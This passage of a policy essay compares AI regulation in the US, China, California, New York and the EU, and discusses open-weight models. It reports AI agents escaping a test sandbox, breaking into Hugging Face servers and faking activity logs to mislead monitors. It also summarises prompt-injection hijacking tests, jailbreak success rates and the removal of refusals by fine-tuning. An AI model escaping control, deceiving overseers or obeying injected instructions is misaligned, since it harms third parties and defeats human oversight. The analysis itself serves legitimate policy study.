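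President Trump expanded this system on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order, with an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be for the test to cover it. The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release. An earlier draft set this at 90 days, but the industry objected, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order expressly rules out any licence or clearance requirement.

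*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials finalised the tests on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason does not apply to the procedure and pass marks, and without these outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

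### China's filing test

China requires approval for many models before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials call this a filing, but a company cannot launch the service until they accept it. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee, gives the details. A national standard with the same approach took effect in November 2025.

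| Type of question | Minimum number in the company's bank | Minimum number sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company tests the model itself or hires someone else to, and officials then review the results and run their own tests. The 31 risks include inciting subversion of the state, promoting violence, discrimination, infringing copyright and giving unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political.

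The test measures reasonably well how often a chatbot produces forbidden content in reply to typical questions. A model that wrongly answers 15 of 300 questions just passes, and its true failure rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a weapon. The test also does not measure what an AI agent can do. The 31 risks do not include skill at breaking into computers, so Mythos Preview could have passed if it gave acceptable answers about history and politics. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China, including those deployed only internally and probably those in a restricted release such as Project Glasswing.

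### For and against state approval

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Supporters of government approval can also argue that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor sells a similar model. Kolt's objection to leaving risk management to companies also applies, because most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence is possible.

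Opponents reply that officials are no better than developers at forecasting unexpected abilities, and that a model may recognise an official test too. The EU's AI Office already has too few staff to examine every model. While officials examine a model, defenders cannot use it, and foreign developers can continue to publish theirs. GPT-5.5 went on general sale without causing a cyber catastrophe, so a regulator that had blocked every model near Mythos Preview's level would have stopped at least one release that turned out to be tolerable.

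Governments can also use approval for political ends. A judge had already found in March that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it, and the June export order, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave the company no published standard to meet. This is a strong argument against discretionary approval, but a weaker one against a law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, because the alternative to such a law in the United States has turned out to be an export order.

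The case for approval is strongest where officials can measure a dangerous ability and have a realistic way to limit it. Hacking ability is easier to measure than hidden objectives, and Project Glasswing shows one way to limit it, by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. Officials would also need to be able to revoke approval, as they can for self-driving cars in Britain, because Anthropic learned some of what it most needed to know about Mythos Preview only after people had started using it.

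## California's frontier model law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. It does not specify how safe a model must be, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

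### The vetoed bill

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two conditions would have covered much the same models, because 10^26 operations cost about $112 million at $2 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for the EU threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked the developer every year. Fines for violations that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

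OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) described it as imposing a form of liability on developers. The news site Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical".

Newsom argued in his veto message that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, The Hill reported. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies to any rule based on a model's size, including SB 53, which kept the figure of 10^26. The larger change in SB 53 was to what developers had to do.

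### From safety duties to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so the group thought the state should let them design their own precautions. It also wanted the state to have ways to check developers' claims, such as outside evaluations, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

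Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill at one point required audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but it later lost that requirement. A later Assembly analysis shows that late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some reportable incidents to those that had already caused harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to industry lobbying.

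### Who must do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets different duties for "frontier developers" and "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

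| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report at each release | State the model's intended uses and any restrictions | Also summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Internal deployment | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |
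| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | Report them to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish protected employees | Also run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A developer that made very little use of outside assessors could meet that requirement by saying so. A developer can change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

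The summaries about internal deployment go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. This is one of the law's more original provisions, and it addresses the risk that a model could cause damage inside a company before anyone outside has heard of it. But three months is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the announcement.

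### Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year would fall outside the definition because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

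A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

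The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first three kinds become reportable only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California until the theft had led to death or injury. The EU treats such a theft as a serious incident in itself. The EU's approach is better here because a report is most useful before the thieves have copied or used the model.

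### Whistleblowers

An employee may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law. However, an engineer outside the safety team who reports dangerous but legal conduct may have no protection, and a lot of dangerous conduct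 may be legal because the law has so few safety requirements.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that replaced most of it with rules close to California's.

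| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
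| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, whereas California gave the work to an emergency agency and the attorney general. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

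### Why let companies write the standard

A regulator that does not know the right safety standard can still require a company to state one and follow it. Nobody can yet specify which test results make a frontier model safe enough to release, but a court can decide whether a company did what it promised. SB 53 makes safety frameworks, which used to be voluntary, mandatory and enforceable. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

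Publication should also have effects without court action. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks, and legislators can later turn the best practices into requirements. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a first step that mainly produces evidence. Cuéllar contributed to the paper, so it partly defends an approach he helped design.

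Privacy law offers an unflattering precedent. The Federal Trade Commission has punished American companies for breaking their own privacy policies since the late 1990s, and many responded with long, vague policies that permit almost anything. AI companies have the same incentive. If fines were a company's only motive, it would keep a promise when

cost of keeping the promise < q × F

where q is the chance that the attorney general proves a violation and F is the fine. With a fine of $1 million and an even chance of losing in court, the company would spend up to $500,000 to keep its word. Delaying a product that earns $10 million a week by just one week would cost 20 times as much. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

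Critics therefore want larger fines, and they also object that companies write their own standards. Larger fines can make this second problem worse, because a company facing a $100 million fine for breaking a promise has more reason to promise little. Larger fines work best alongside a minimum standard that the company does not write, as in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. A company may also keep its promises to protect its reputation or because an injured person's lawyer might quote its framework in court. Losing a permit hurt Cruise much more than the fines did, but SB 53 gives California no permit to withdraw.

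### The first year

The law began to affect what companies wrote before it took effect. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The new framework covered cyberattacks, a risk that SB 53 lists but that the voluntary policy did not treat as one of its main risks. But having two documents also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which the law does not enforce.

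The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute supports the theory in one respect, since outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a published promise. It also shows how much depends on the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had written itself.

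That month Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

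KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why the incident fell outside the law. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is less certain, because the statute excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, outside investigators also found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive those monitoring them. The incident would still have been reportable only if it demonstrated a materially increased risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the Act gives no method for deciding that.

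Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition would have been easier to meet, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk. A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrower law, saying it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but an AI agent escaping its developer's control is close to the legislature's central concern.

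Even if an incident is not reportable, the developer may have broken its own framework, which must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the intrusion and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The investigation could show whether officials can hold a company to its own framework.

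The public cannot yet judge the reporting system as a whole. The emergency office must produce annual summaries of incidents only from 1 January 2027, and these will be anonymised and aggregated. If companies have filed only one or two reports, the first summary may reveal very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

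The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it explains the change. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

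### Changes after the intrusion

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

On 9 September Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not conduct audits covered by the law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing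 laws* (2026). The register could make audits more trustworthy, but SB 53 still requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

The legislature must pass another law to update SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53*, an earlier draft let the attorney general write rules, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. ARI considered the difficulty of updating the law one reason not to copy it nationally.

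### Washington and the states

The AI industry's main argument against state laws is that 50 of them would be costly to follow and might conflict. So far the frontier laws mostly overlap. A company can meet both California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours. SB 53 also overrides new local rules on the subject, and lets the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. The duplication adds a modest cost for companies with revenue above $500 million. A conflict would be more serious, for example if one state required a company to publish details that another required it to keep secret.

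State regulation also raises a question of democratic authority. California's legislature is setting rules for models that people use across the country, and some of the dangers concern national security. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said Congress should regulate instead, but Congress has not done so.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. The order also threatened to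 withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. To block one, the government must persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The constitutional argument that one state may not burden the whole country's commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

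Freedom of speech may be a stronger ground for challenging disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 with a similar objection to another law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. California could reply that safety tests and incident reports are more factual than opinions about hate speech, but a framework also contains the company's judgements about which risks are acceptable.

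In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft House bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By the end of September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on those dangers before the elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). Companies had meanwhile begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

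Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation.

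Companies and safety advocates could compromise on a federal law that gives companies one national rulebook but imposes stronger duties than SB 53 does. They would have to agree on whether states could add to the federal rules. If Congress barred additions, states could not respond to the next unexpected incident, so the federal law would need a way to change faster than Congress usually acts.

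## DeepSeek's open-weight models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which reasons step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. Within weeks, regulators restricted DeepSeek's chatbot and several governments banned it from official devices. Neither measure affected the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

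### The copies and the bans

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, said its users had published more than 500 modified versions within about a week. Microsoft began offering R1 from its own cloud servers on 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later. In February the American search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions about China that the original avoided.

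Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they used to train it, and gave them 20 days to answer (Garante, 2025). They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted their processing of Italian users' data on 30 January. The app was no longer in Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still use the web version. As datenschutz notizen explains, this brought the companies under EU data protection law.

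By mid-February, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and the states of Texas and New York had barred DeepSeek from official devices. Their main worry was that the app sent users' data to China.

These measures were reasonable responses to that worry, but they applied only to DeepSeek's service and to officials' phones. An Italian firm that ran R1 on its own server sent DeepSeek no data, so the privacy complaint did not arise. But the Garante's order could not protect anyone if the model gave dangerous answers, because every copy would have kept working even if DeepSeek had obeyed the order completely or gone out of business.

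### Why the usual remedies fail

Suppose a developer learns that criminals are using its model to write malicious software. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, every request passes through them. The developer can find the criminals in its logs, close their accounts, correct the model for everyone overnight or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, each of these remedies fails for its own reason:

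- Monitoring fails because the requests go to the user's own computer. The developer may never learn of the misuse.
- Cutting off a user fails because there is no account to close. A licence can forbid the misuse, but the developer would have to find the user and sue.
- A patch fails because the old version still works, and someone who is misusing it has no reason to replace it. DeepSeek published an improved R1 in May 2025, but anyone could go on using the January version.
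- A recall fails because nobody knows who has a copy. Hugging Face can delete the files from its site, but anyone who has downloaded them can post them somewhere else.

Waymo could repair its whole fleet within days because it owned every car. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

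Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded model keeps this training. But the training works by adjusting the same parameters that hold the model's other abilities, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. Further training can remove the refusals without removing the model's knowledge, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Classifiers like those used with Fable 5 are even easier to avoid, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

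### The American tests

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US agency NIST in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

The security results were worse. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by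 nearly 1,000% since January.

The hijacking result matters most to honest companies, because an agent that strangers can take over endangers the company that deploys it. The jailbreaking result is less useful for judging the risk from criminals, because a criminal who has a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, and one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read it with some care. CAISI's later reports were less one-sided. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

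V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71%. CAISI combined its benchmarks by a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

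In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, as any attacker could.

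### How far open models trail

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Other 2026 estimates range from four to eight months.

| Tester | Ability | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best available on each day since January | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
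| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI, which included tests that outside developers could not train on, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its general estimate may be too low for this reason, and because closed developers sometimes do not release their best models.

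A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. It scored 32.2% on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

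A law that binds only closed developers therefore works for a limited time. If it requires safeguards against hacking, an attacker who waits for a comparable open-weight model can avoid them. If it delays releases, the length of the delay matters:

head start of the closed model = lag − delay

If open models lag closed ones by six months, a two-month review of a closed model gives defenders four months to use it before an open model matches it. With a nine-month review, the open model would come out three months before the closed one. The formula assumes that delaying the closed model does not slow its imitators, which may be wrong if they learn from its answers.

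### Distillation

Developers can use distillation to learn from a stronger closed model. They send it many questions, keep the good answers, and train their own model to reproduce them. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach a result. The new model can acquire some of the stronger model's skills without its safeguards, because the classifiers that protect a hosted model stay on the original developer's servers.

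On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the six companies took billions of tokens from the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reportedly got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the evasion, the breach of the American companies' terms and the scale.

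China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The state-run Global Times, which published the article, added that the agencies had released no evidence.

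The charge of a double standard is only partly fair. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. But the advisory's dates don't fit. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and most of the others also appeared after the original R1, so all of these could have contributed only to later versions. The errors make it harder to tell how much of DeepSeek's early success came from distillation, though they don't refute the accusation.

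The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also mislead customers whom a company wrongly suspects. None of these steps affects a model that has already been trained on the companies' answers and whose weights are public.

### How the law treats open weights

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of some open-weight models do not have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.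 A developer that charges for the model or forbids commercial use does not qualify.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fails both tests because its training compute is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. The leading Chinese models have stayed below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. California's threshold is higher, at 10^26. The European Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but an order to withdraw it would stop only the official supply.

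American policy has been to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify limits and advised the government to keep gathering evidence. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models and told CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

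The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report compares the models to network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can run a downloaded model without contacting its maker. But the company still depends on the maker for the next version, and ordinary tests might miss a hidden flaw in the current one.

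### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking its developer, as CAISI did when it found and published DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking. Developers of closed models can refuse such tests. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release. Access to parameters also matters for research, as it did for the three teams that found the hidden objective Marks and colleagues had planted in a model.

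Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. The lower prices let universities and small firms do work they could not otherwise afford. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American startups asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

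A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, keep patients' records there, and adapt the model to its work. No supplier can change or withdraw the model. The value of this control became obvious in June 2026, when an export order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 for all its customers. No government could have switched off an open model such as GLM-5.2 in the same way.

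In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

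According to The Next Web, Delangue went further, arguing that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He pointed out that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

Willison's example is a convincing case for publishing models like GLM-5.2, which was good enough to read the logs but much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. It is a weaker case for publishing a frontier model. Closed developers could also meet part of the need by vetting security staff in advance, as Anthropic began to do in October. But a company attacked over a weekend may not have applied, and may not want to send its logs to anyone.

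### Acting before release, on hosts or on defences

The last chance to control a model's weights is just before the developer publishes them. Kimi K3 is a useful precedent. Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's weights at the end of July 2026, and the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while there was still time to reconsider. A law could require a similar interval between assessment and release, and forbid publication if the model were too dangerous. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and so judge the model by what it can do rather than by what it refuses. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. That may work for some biology, but hacking skill comes from ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

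Only China can impose such a rule on Chinese developers. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, China's filing test checks what a public chatbot says and does not cover hacking, but analysts think this may soon change as Chinese models approach the frontier. If the United States banned only American open models, companies that want open weights would be left with mostly Chinese ones. The House committee already complains that the United States lacks a competitive alternative.

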